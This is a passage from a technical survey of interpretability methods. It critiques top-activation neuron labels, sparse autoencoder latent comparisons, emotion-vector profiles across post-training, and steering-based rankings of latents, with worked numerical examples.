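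Part of this result may come from ablating channels by setting them to zero, which also removes the baseline activation a channel has on nearly every image. If a channel had an activation of 1 on ordinary images and 10 on a few special ones, replacing its activation with the average would barely affect the ordinary images, and the special ones would account for a larger share of the total. Computing Top Impact with averages instead of zeros would show how much of the effect depends on differences between images, which are what a label is supposed to describe.

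Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts instead of a single one. To predict an activation from a description such as "2 × dog + 1 × pet", they multiply each weight by the probability that its concept is in the image and add the results. They fit the weights to the whole range of activations. In the last block of ResNet-50, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.09 for MILAN.

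They also replaced the true activations with the predicted ones and measured how much this changed the network's loss. A score of 1 means no change, and 0 means as much change as replacing every activation with the neuron's average. MILAN scored 0.014, CLIP-Dissect 0.022 and the best version of the new method 0.073. The score of 0.073 is consistent with the much higher correlation of 0.38, because a prediction with correlation $r$ typically leaves errors about $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times as large as always predicting the average would. For $r = 0.38$ this factor is 0.93, so the errors are only 7 percent smaller. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that much of the remaining error comes from neurons that have no simple description, of which there are many.

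### Different concepts at different strengths

Two neurons in the last block show when a label from the top examples works and when it fails. Neuron 140 responds to birds throughout its range, with different kinds of bird at different strengths, so "bird" is a reasonable label at every activation level. Neuron 136 responds to snowmobiles, skis and other snowy subjects at high activations but to dogs and similar animals at lower ones, so methods that use only the top images miss the animals.

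Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, build on this idea by assigning each concept a range of a neuron's activations. They worked with language models and with texts that already had labels, such as news articles about business, sport, world affairs or science and technology. Like Bolukbasi and colleagues, they use "neuron" for one coordinate of a layer's output. For each neuron and concept, they calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activations on texts about that concept. The concept's range is

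$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

which covers about 99 percent of a normal distribution. The activations for each concept did follow a roughly normal distribution in nearly every neuron of the Llama model they tested. In one neuron, science and technology articles with average activations were about microchips, whereas those at the upper end of the range included stories about subscription prices and mobile phone contracts. The strongest examples were therefore less typical of the concept than the middling ones.

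To test the ranges, Haider and colleagues tried to make a model fail on one class without affecting the others. They either set a large share of the neurons to zero on every text, or set the same neurons to zero only when their activation fell inside the target concept's range. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model and dataset | Target class, whole neuron | Target class, range only | Other classes, whole neuron | Other classes, range only |
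|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia topics | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

The narrower intervention did almost the same damage to the target class and less to the others. Less damage is partly inevitable, because the narrower intervention leaves alone some activations that the broader one removes. A control that blocked an equally wide range unrelated to the concept would have made the result more convincing. The large losses on Llama's other classes suggest that the concepts' ranges overlap a lot. If two concepts have the same standard deviation and their means are one standard deviation apart, the first concept's range contains 93 percent of the second's activations.

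Accuracy depends only on which class comes first, so it can hide changes in the probabilities. With GPT-2 on news articles, limiting the intervention to a range reduced the accuracy loss on the other classes, but the average probability of the correct class fell more (22 points compared with 16). For this dataset, accuracy and probability therefore support different conclusions about which intervention did less collateral damage.

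### Labels as predictions

One can also treat a label as a claim and try to refute it. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this with the GPT-4 labels for GPT-2 XL neurons in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Each label had a score for how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from the label alone. The researchers randomly sampled 300 labels that scored at least 0.8, a threshold that only about 0.6 percent of the neurons reached.

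The first test checked whether each neuron was active on exactly the words its label described. On average, the neuron was active on 64 percent of the words its label covered (precision), and the label covered 50 percent of the words that activated the neuron (recall). One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it was active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The test counts any activation above zero, however weak, so some of these errors may have little effect on the model.

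Labels with such errors can still get high scores because GPT-4's score uses only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The error appears only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction $q$ of the excerpts in the corpus does, the probability of that is

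$$1 - (1-q)^5 \approx 5q$$

For a word found in one excerpt in a thousand, the incorrect label would pass about 99.5 percent of the time. EleutherAI, a research group that works on automatically scoring labels for sparse autoencoder latents, describes a related gap, where a language model asked to write test sentences from a label may produce only one of the kinds of text that activate the latent.

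The second test used activation patching. If certain neurons represent years, replacing their activations on "The year after 2023 is" with their activations on "The year after 2000 is" should change the model's answer from 2024 to 2001. Huang and colleagues designed similar tasks for numbers, verbs and places. They patched the neurons whose labels matched the concept with the highest scores, and compared the effect with that of patching random neurons.

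The labelled neurons did no better than random ones on most tasks, though numbers were an exception. Selecting neurons that were highly active on words for the concept and not very active on the other words in the test sentences worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20 percent by this measure accounted for 80 percent of the effect. This suggests that activations contain information about which neurons matter, and that labels based largely on the top examples miss it. But 20 percent of a layer is hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron reliably changed the answer. Part of the failure therefore comes from expecting one neuron to represent a whole concept.

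In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) had warned about both problems. They identify three assumptions that pictures of top examples encourage: that the examples are representative of the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of what the network does, and that its behaviour is representative of the network's. The sentiment unit discovered in 2017 shows why the second can be wrong. It had a clear meaning, but Leavitt and Morcos cite a later study in which removing it barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. So even a label that accurately describes a neuron's whole response curve can fail to show how important the neuron is. Labels can fail similarly when researchers use the labelled latents for steering.

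### Sampling below the top

The strongest examples are still worth looking at. In ResNet-50, an image in a neuron's top 15 has on average 8.6 times the impact of a typical image, and 10.6 times in the last block. These images make up a small share of the total impact because there are only 15 of them. Oikarinen and Weng also cite experiments in which people could often make sense of a neuron's very highest activations but soon struggled when they had to consider more of its range. The highest activations may be the easiest part of a neuron's behaviour to understand, and a sensible place to look for a hypothesis.

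*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) sets a higher standard for describing what activates a latent in a sparse autoencoder. The description should make sense on a diverse dataset, including artificial examples written to test it. It should also be consistent with what happens in later layers when someone changes the latent's value. The first condition addresses the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found, and the second requires the kind of intervention that Huang and colleagues used.

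Researchers can also show examples from the rest of the activation range, but which examples readers see depends on how the range is divided. Anthropic's 2024 report *Scaling Monosemanticity* showed examples from evenly spaced intervals of activation. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that this overrepresents rare, strong activations. Its example is a latent that Anthropic named after the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's automatic ratings, the median text that activated the latent had nothing to do with the bridge. The notes estimate from a graph that the name fits less than 10 percent of the latent's activations. They recommend using deciles, which each contain a tenth of the activations.

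Suppose a latent is active 1,000 times, with 900 activations between 0 and 1, 90 between 1 and 5, and 10 between 5 and 10. If a display divides the range from 0 to 10 into ten equal intervals and shows one example from each, nine of the ten examples come from the strongest 10 percent of activations. If it used deciles instead, only one would. Printing the number of activations in each interval would let readers correct for the overrepresentation of strong activations. Leavitt and Morcos similarly recommend showing where the chosen examples lie in the overall distribution.

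A reply to the notes argues that counting every activation equally gives small activations too much weight, because removing them affects the model's loss less than removing large ones. It suggests weighting each activation by its size. If the three groups in the example have average activations of 0.3, 2.5 and 7, their totals are 270, 225 and 70. The weakest group then makes up 48 percent of the total instead of 90 percent, and the strongest 12 percent instead of 1 percent. This is a better guide to the latent's effect if the effect is roughly proportional to the activation. A small activation can still matter more than its size suggests if it changes a close decision.

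The right weighting also depends on the use. A company that wants an alarm for faulty model-written code could monitor a latent labelled "code error". According to the notes, such a latent is also active on many things that aren't errors, so a low threshold would cause false alarms and a high one would miss some real errors. The strongest-activating examples can't show where to set the threshold, because the difficult cases all have weaker activations.

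To compare a neuron in two models, the film company should sample reviews across the range of activations in both. If it sampled only reviews that activated the neuron in the old model, it would notice that the activation on ordinary favourable reviews had dropped from 3 to 0, but it would miss the unfavourable reviews about sequels, which had an activation of zero before retraining. With the combined sample, it could ablate the neuron in both models and compare how much each review's score changes.

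## Sparse autoencoder features that look the same

A neuron's list of top examples is short because researchers stop reading after ten or twenty. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to produce a short list, with only a few latents active at once, many of which have readable labels. Researchers may therefore compare two models just by checking whether the same latents are active, or whether their latents are equally easy to label.

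### What a list of active latents leaves out

An SAE's encoder first gives every latent a score. A standard SAE keeps all the positive scores, whereas a TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest of them. If $p_j$ is the score of latent $j$, its activation in a TopK SAE is

$$a_j = \begin{cases} p_j & \text{if } p_j \text{ is one of the } k \text{ largest positive scores} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

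*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) mostly studies SAEs for the small language model Pythia-70M that have 32,768 latents, of which 16 are active at each word position. When an SAE fixes the number of active latents like this, the number is the same for any two models, however differently they work. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves this number out when comparing models before and after further training.

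Knowing which latents are active is more informative, but a list of them, like any ordinal summary, omits how active each one is. It also omits their decoder directions, which determine what each latent adds to the reconstruction. If researchers retrain the SAE on the new model, latent 300 can keep its number but have a different direction. If the new direction is 60 degrees from the old one, the same activation contributes only half as much along the old direction.

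The latents don't capture all of the model's activity. At the two layers Li uses most, the SAEs leave 12.5 and 14.8 percent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and a change in that remainder may not alter the list. The list also doesn't show how later layers use a latent. They may respond strongly to one direction and hardly at all to another.

### Small changes that rewrite the list

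A small change in the model can also change the list a lot. In a TopK SAE with $k = 3$ and scores of 5.00, 3.00, 1.02 and 1.00, the third and fourth scores differ by only 0.02. If the fourth score rises by 0.03, that latent's activation jumps from 0 to 1.03, and the third latent's drops from 1.02 to 0.

Li measured how often this happens by removing one active latent's contribution at one layer and checking which latents were active at the next. Across five pairs of TopK SAEs, the list of active latents at the next layer changed in 74 to 89 percent of cases. Reducing the latent's activation by only a tenth still changed the list in 19 to 25 percent of cases. When the list changed, the latents that entered or left it accounted for 73 to 84 percent of the squared change in activations. In a standard SAE, where activations rise gradually from zero, latents that switched on or off accounted for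 only 5 percent.

Li also compared these changes with the actual change in the model's activations. When decoded, the entering and leaving latents typically implied a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual one, and a change in the reconstruction error cancelled the excess. So when two lists from a TopK SAE differ, part of the difference may come from the cut-off. Reporting the rank gap, or the size of the change in the original activations, would help readers judge how much.

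Other kinds of SAE have unstable lists too. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared prompts such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". They reasoned that a yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents active on "shovel" should stay active when the adjective is added. If $F_0$ is the set of latents active on the noun alone and $F_m$ the set active on the same noun after $m$ adjectives, the share lost is

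$$\frac{|F_0 \setminus F_m|}{|F_0|}$$

Across 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, this share was typically between 20 and 60 percent. It rose with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. A TopK SAE has to drop an old latent whenever a new one enters a full list, but the main experiments used a JumpReLU SAE, which has no fixed list length because each latent is active whenever its score exceeds its own threshold.

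The model may still have had the information. In the middle layers of the main model, about 60 percent of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. Of these, around 80 percent had scores near zero on the noun at the layer where they went missing, and few had strongly negative scores. Bolik and colleagues conclude that the latents had faded rather than been suppressed.

Near-zero scores don't show how active the latents were originally. A latent counts as lost whether it fell from just above its threshold to just below it or from ten times its threshold. Weighting each lost latent by its original activation would separate the two cases. Some losses may also be correct, because the adjective changes the word before "shovel" from "a" to "yellow", so a latent for nouns that directly follow "a" should switch off. The experiment is good evidence against treating active latents as a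 simple list of an object's properties, but it doesn't establish that the representation of the shovel changed by 20 to 60 percent.

### Good labels from random networks

Researchers often compare SAEs by how well people or language models can label their latents, rather than by matching individual latents. Random weights are a useful check on these scores, as they were on attribution maps.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word at the input. As a control, they also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding, so no word had a consistent representation.

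They sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model wrote a label for each latent and then judged, from the label alone, whether the words marked in a set of examples activated it. The score was the AUROC, which here is the probability that the judge rates a random correct example above a random incorrect one. This score is ordinal and counts any activation above zero as "active", so it doesn't measure the size of the activations or their effect on the model.

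The trained and random networks had similar label scores in many settings, most clearly at 6.9 billion parameters, while the noise control scored near chance. Standard measures of reconstruction quality were often similar too. A random network can't predict text, so similar label scores are poor evidence that two networks compute in similar ways.

Heap and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is in the language itself. Suppose each input $x$ is a sum of a few features from a large set, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

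$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions differ, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can still find them. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which sometimes made the activations look sparser than the inputs in small simulations. The researchers did not determine which effect matters more.

Another measure did separate the models. For each latent, they calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token $t$ (a word or part of a word) in its maximally activating examples, and then the entropy:

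$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that is active only on "film" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise this way, which suggests that many of their latents simply detected one or a few tokens. Such latents are easy to label, which may be why they score well. High entropy doesn't prove that a latent represents an abstract concept, though, because the noise control also had high entropy.

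Label scores sometimes distinguish trained networks from random ones. Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference for a one-layer transformer, and Heap and colleagues found lower scores for random copies of their smallest model. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They don't claim SAEs learn nothing from training. An average over 100 latents could easily hide a minority that reflect sophisticated computation.

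A related test randomises the SAE instead of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose encoder or decoder directions had to stay at or near their random starting values. On a language model's activations, these SAEs scored 0.87 for labels, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether single latents pick out known concepts. One version was only partly random, because its decoder directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. A direction of length 1 can meet that condition and still have a learned component of length 0.6 perpendicular to its starting direction.

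Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Only a few features were active at a time, and some were active much more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, mainly the most frequent ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. So good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the features that generated the data.

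Measures that use human annotations may do better. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares latents with concepts that people marked in photographs. Its matching scores dropped sharply when an untrained SAE or random activations replaced a trained SAE. This is an easier test than the one used by Heap and colleagues, because their SAEs were fully trained and only the underlying model was random.

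### Emotion profiles before and after post-training

Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) compares values instead of lists or label scores. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. The resulting vectors aren't SAE latents, but comparing them across models raises the same problems.

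The researchers used the emotion vectors to compare the base model with the model after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For each model, they calculated the cosine similarity between each vector and the activations just before the assistant's reply. The two models' similarities had a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones.

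These correlations are calculated from values, not ranks. Squaring them shows that a linear function of one profile can account for 69 percent of the variation in the other for neutral prompts and 45 percent for challenging ones. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the base model's structure as largely preserved, which fits the figure for neutral prompts better than the one for challenging prompts.

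Post-training also raised "brooding", "gloomy", "reflective", "vulnerable" and "sad" in the profiles and lowered "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate". The shifts were similar on neutral and challenging prompts (correlation 0.90), though somewhat larger on the challenging ones.

A list of the most active emotions could easily miss a difference between two models. In one test prompt, a user had stopped talking to most people and relied on the AI for company. "Empathetic" and "loving" were highly active in both models, but the post-trained model's activations had also shifted away from "elated" and towards "weary" and "gloomy".

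The shifts may be highly correlated because post-training adds the same vector $u$ to the activations on every prompt. The dot product with each emotion vector $v_i$ would then change by $v_i \cdot u$, whatever the prompt is about. Adding $u$ could change the emotional tone, or it could change how the model represents the start of any reply in a way that happens to overlap with the emotion vectors. The replies support the first explanation, though they were selected examples. For instance, the base model responded to extravagant praise by saying it was flattered, while the post-trained model said such praise made it a bit uncomfortable.

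Sofroniew and colleagues also assume that the vectors keep their meaning through post-training. They did not measure whether each emotion's direction had changed, but they consider the assumption consistent with their results and with earlier observations of the same model. If the direction for "gloomy" did change, a fixed vector would give a different reading even if the model represented gloom as strongly as before.

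Some kinds of training can rotate decoder directions, so a latent can have the same number in two SAEs without having the same meaning. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that had been trained further to answer questions about images. They continued training the original model's SAEs on the new model's activations, so each latent kept its number. The decoder directions stayed close to the originals when the researchers used only text positions, but many in the early layers rotated a long way when they included image positions.

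Latents were counted as adapted to images if they were active on images and their directions were among the 25 percent that had rotated most. This cut-off is ordinal, because there is always a most-rotated quarter, even if no direction has rotated far. The angles are needed to tell whether those latents changed substantially.

Another way to check a latent's meaning is to compare which inputs activate it in each model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) does this for latents trained to capture how a reasoning model differs from its base model. If a latent is active on 2 percent of inputs, the method takes the top-scoring 2 percent in each model and measures how much each set overlaps with the original inputs. The overlap was higher for the reasoning model, as expected. Because the method takes the same share of inputs from each model, a general rise or fall in the scores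 doesn't affect the result.

### Fine-tuning through a fixed dictionary

A simpler approach is to keep one SAE fixed and run both models' activations through it. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, did this with Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, and the public Gemma Scope 2 SAEs. Chopra trained separate copies of the model on different tasks and compared the activations on held-out examples before and after. The table gives average cosine similarities at the end of training for three of the four tasks, using the SAEs with 262,144 latents:

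| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Chopra concludes that the activations' apparent stability hides a large change in what they represent. The latents do respond more, but the original activations were less stable than a cosine of 0.96 makes them seem. When two activation vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.96, their difference is 28 percent as long as either vector.

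The contrast may also have little to do with sparse features. Suppose every activation vector is the sum of a component of length 10 that is the same for all texts and a perpendicular component of length 3 that depends on the text. If fine-tuning changes only the direction of the second component, a cosine of 0.96 between the full vectors before and after fine-tuning implies a cosine of only 0.52 between their text-dependent components. An SAE subtracts a constant vector before encoding, which can remove much of the shared component. Comparing the activations without the SAE, after subtracting their average, would show how much of the drop this explains. Latents crossing their thresholds could account for some of the rest.

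Chopra also looked for the latents that fine-tuning disrupts most. The method finds the main directions in which training moved the activations, pushes the original model's activations along each one, and records which latents switch on or off. Training the model to refuse harmful requests appeared to flip 30 latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. No other task flipped more latents at layer 7 than at layer 22. Chopra takes this as a sign that safety training works differently.

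The method keeps the ten most frequently flipped latents for each direction with an unusually high flip rate. Layer 7 had three such directions and layer 22 had one, so the totals had to be 30 and 10 latents. The same rule gives the totals for the other three tasks. Each total is therefore ten times the number of unusual directions and doesn't show how many latents changed.

None of these comparisons measures how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training. Chen and colleagues measured this for Qwen3-1.7B, another small language model. They multiplied the activation of each latent at layer 14 by that of each latent at layer 22, averaged the products over 500 texts, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. They calculated the Jaccard overlap between models.

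After supervised fine-tuning on examples of function calling, in which a model writes instructions for other software, the overlap with the original model was about 0.94, so fine-tuning replaced roughly 300 of the 10,000 pairs. Two runs of the same training with different random seeds differed from each other by about 185 pairs. Fine-tuning therefore changed more pairs than changing the seed did, but the difference between seeds was more than half as large.

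With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the trained models were no further from the original than from each other. But their accuracy at function calling rose measurably on 100 test questions, while the gain from supervised fine-tuning was too small to distinguish from zero. The list therefore changed more under supervised fine-tuning, which had the less visible effect on the task. Chen and colleagues draw no conclusion from this contrast because they measured overlap on general text and accuracy on function calls. The GRPO runs also differed in length, and one used a different reward, which makes a small effect harder to detect.

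They also tried the cosine similarity of the weights, which takes the strength of each pair into account. It varied so little between runs that rounding could have distorted the comparison, so they relied on the overlap. They claim only that the pattern of joint activation changed, not that the mechanism did, partly because a causal test gave mixed results.

### From changed latents to a changed output

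Whether a changed latent matters depends on what uses it. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) studied how latents respond to adding an irrelevant sentence to a prompt, changing its format or editing its wording. Across 27 SAEs from eight language models, changes to the context or format produced stronger recurring responses than small wording edits.

For two of the models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, they trained a linear classifier to judge from the latents whether a prompt was harmful. If $w_j$ is the classifier's weight for latent $j$ and $\delta_j$ the change in that latent's activation, scaled as in the classifier, then the classifier's score changes by exactly

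$$\Delta z = \sum_j w_j\,\delta_j$$

A latent with a weight of 2 and a change of 0.1 contributes 0.2, while one with a weight of 0.5 and a change of 3 contributes 1.5. Ranking the latents by weight would put the smaller contributor first. Mei and Ma likewise found that the latents with the largest weights contributed 0.110 on average in Gemma and 0.188 in Llama, whereas latents chosen for large, consistent changes contributed 0.240 and 0.370.

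However, the size of the changes poorly predicted the classifier's mistakes, because contributions with opposite signs cancel. The original score also matters, because reversing a close decision takes a smaller shift than reversing a confident one. In Gemma, the classifier's score before the change predicted repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.863, and subtracting the selected latents' signed contributions raised the AUROC to 0.935.

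These contributions are exact because the classifier is linear and Mei and Ma know its weights. The later layers of a language model are not linear, so the combined effect of several latents may not equal the sum of their separate effects. The classifier is also separate from the language model, which may make little use of the latents that the classifier depends on most.

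## Steering as a test of feature rankings

To find out what a latent does in the language model itself, and not just in a separate classifier, researchers can change it and see what happens to the output. Steering is a common way to do this. With direction $v$ and strength $\alpha$, the steered activations are

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

To steer with an SAE latent, researchers usually take its decoder direction as $v$. A positive $\alpha$ amplifies the latent and a negative one suppresses it.

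Most rankings of latents are based on activations. A researcher might rank latents by how much more active they are on favourable reviews than on unfavourable ones. This shows when each latent is active, but not how it affects the model's output. Steering tests whether the ranking also predicts this effect. If it does, steering along the directions of the top-ranked latents should make the model's writing more favourable than steering along those of lower-ranked ones.

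### Changes below the top word

Suppose a model gives "great" a probability of 0.60 as the next word and "terrible" 0.30, and steering changes these to 0.46 and 0.44. "Great" still ranks first and "terrible" second, so a ranked list of the most likely words shows no effect. But the gap between their log-probabilities, which equals their logit difference, has fallen from 0.69 to 0.04, so steering has removed nearly all of the model's preference for "great" over "terrible". Sampling would now produce "terrible" 44 percent of the time instead of 30 percent. If the change in the gap is proportional to the steering strength, steering 7 percent more strongly would reverse the order.

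When a model chooses between two answers, the probability of one answer rises whenever its logit advantage over the other does, as *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) points out. Probabilities and logits therefore order the model's preferences identically, but they can rank the effects of steering differently. Steering that raises the logit advantage from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73. Steering that raises it from 4 to 6 has twice the effect on the logits, but raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998.

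### Detecting a word and producing it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give each latent two scores. They first list the 20 tokens that its decoder direction favours most, by applying the matrix that converts the model's final activations into logits. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they steer the model strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at whichever listed token then ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they compute

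$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. The formula for $P$ combines rank and probability, but rank has almost no effect on the result. Gemma 2, the model family tested, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 100th keeps 99.96 percent of its probability.

A latent can have a high input score and a near-zero output score, or the reverse. A latent at layer 8 that is active on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A latent at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

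The "primary" latent does affect the output. The model continued as if it had just read "primary", and "school" is a likely next word. The output score does not capture this because it counts only the tokens on the latent's list.

Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 2,600 latents from the smaller of two Gemma 2 models and 4,200 from the larger. Few latents scored high on both. High input scores typically appeared in early layers, while high output scores appeared in late layers, so choosing latents by input score mostly selects ones that do little to promote their own tokens.

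They then steered with these latents on 50 short prompts and counted how many listed tokens appeared among the next 20 generated. The texts averaged 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens for all latents and 1.1 to 1.4 for latents with an output score of at least 0.9. Dropping latents at random made no significant difference. Some of the gain comes from layer depth, because late-layer latents averaged about 0.8 without any filter. The test is also partly circular, because the output score and the count use the same list of tokens.

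AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, avoids the circularity by having a language model judge whether each text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. On the larger Gemma model, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (86 percent) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (21 percent). Arad and colleagues report a "2–3x" improvement, but they measure it from the lower scores in the original AxBench study. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose latent failed the filter. Output scores do help to find latents for steering, but by less than the reported 2–3x.

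### Interpretability scores and steering scores

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, asked whether SAEs with easily labelled latents are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability by how well a language model can predict from a label which texts activate a latent, and they took their steering score from AxBench. Kendall's tau-b between the two scores was 0.298. If there are no ties, the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance.

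The relationship depended on sparsity. Tau-b was 0.54 for SAEs with about 50 active latents and $-0.22$ for those with about 520, although each figure comes from only 15 SAEs.

Wang and colleagues also propose a new way to choose latents. They take the probabilities $p_{(1)}, \dots, p_{(k)}$ of the model's $k$ likeliest next tokens and calculate

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln p_{(j)}$$

They prefer latents whose amplification changes $C_k$ the most, in either direction. Unlike a list of top tokens, this measure responds when probabilities change but their order doesn't. In the example with "great" and "terrible", $C_2$ falls from 0.86 to 0.80. The paper interprets a fall as a sharper distribution, but here the two probabilities have become more equal. This doesn't affect the selection, which uses only the size of the change. Selecting latents this way gave average steering scores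 13 to 41 percent higher than selecting them by output scores, depending on the model.

The tau-b between interpretability and the gain from this selection was $-0.07$. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability and usefulness diverge further for the most effective latents. But they define the gain as the percentage improvement over the same SAE's earlier score. If selection raises a highly interpretable SAE from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less interpretable one from 0.10 to 0.25, the more interpretable SAE steers better both before and after, yet its gain is smaller (100 percent against 150). Interpretability could therefore have a near-zero correlation with the gain and still correlate positively with the final steering scores.

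### Taking the top of the list

Researchers often steer with many latents at once, choosing the top $k$ by a statistic such as the difference in average activation between positive and negative examples. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four such statistics on three tasks, with $k$ from 100 to 1,500. As $k$ increased, steering success generally rose quickly, then levelled off or fell, which suggests that many lower-ranked latents contributed nothing or counteracted the others.

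They also kept the top 50 latents and drew another 50 at random from roughly the next 100 places. Over 32 runs, some of these mixtures beat the original top 100. A few of 32 random sets could easily win by chance, so this is weak evidence against the ranking. If the order carried no information in that part of the list, about half should win.

Their explanation is that SAEs often split one concept among several latents, some of which rank low. They therefore fill part of the set with latents whose directions resemble those of the top-ranked ones. On the sentiment task, this raised the success rate from 59.7 to 62.7 percent for one statistic with Llama 2, and by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points in the other seven combinations of statistic and model, so the original rankings were imperfect but not useless.

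A ranking can also help to choose latents without showing how strongly to push them. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) recorded the smallest steering strength at which each latent raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Latents whose decoder directions had close neighbours tended to need less strength, with a Spearman correlation of up to $-0.55$. But a regression on the same information barely predicted the strength ($R^2$ near zero). The coarse grid of strengths is probably part of the reason. In one setting, 87 of the 88 latents that reached the threshold did so at a strength of 2, 3 or 5.

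### SHAP rankings of latents

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attribution rankings with steering effects for 116 latents in GPT-2 small. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the latents. They used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input to divide credit for the predictions among the latents. For the neural network, the three methods' rankings had pairwise Spearman correlations of 0.42 to 0.80.

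Next they steered with each latent and measured the change in GPT-2's logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful". The table gives Spearman correlations between each score and these effects, with and without their signs:

| Score | Size of effect | Signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |

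SHAP values weakly predicted how much a latent affected the output, but not in which direction. The classifier's weights predicted the direction of the effect better than its size. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods cannot replace an intervention. Some mismatch is unsurprising, because the attributions explain the classifiers, while steering acts on GPT-2, which may use the latents differently.

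The failure on direction may also have a simpler cause. For the linear classifier, a latent's average SHAP score is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j^{\text{eval}} - \bar{x}_j^{\text{background}})$$

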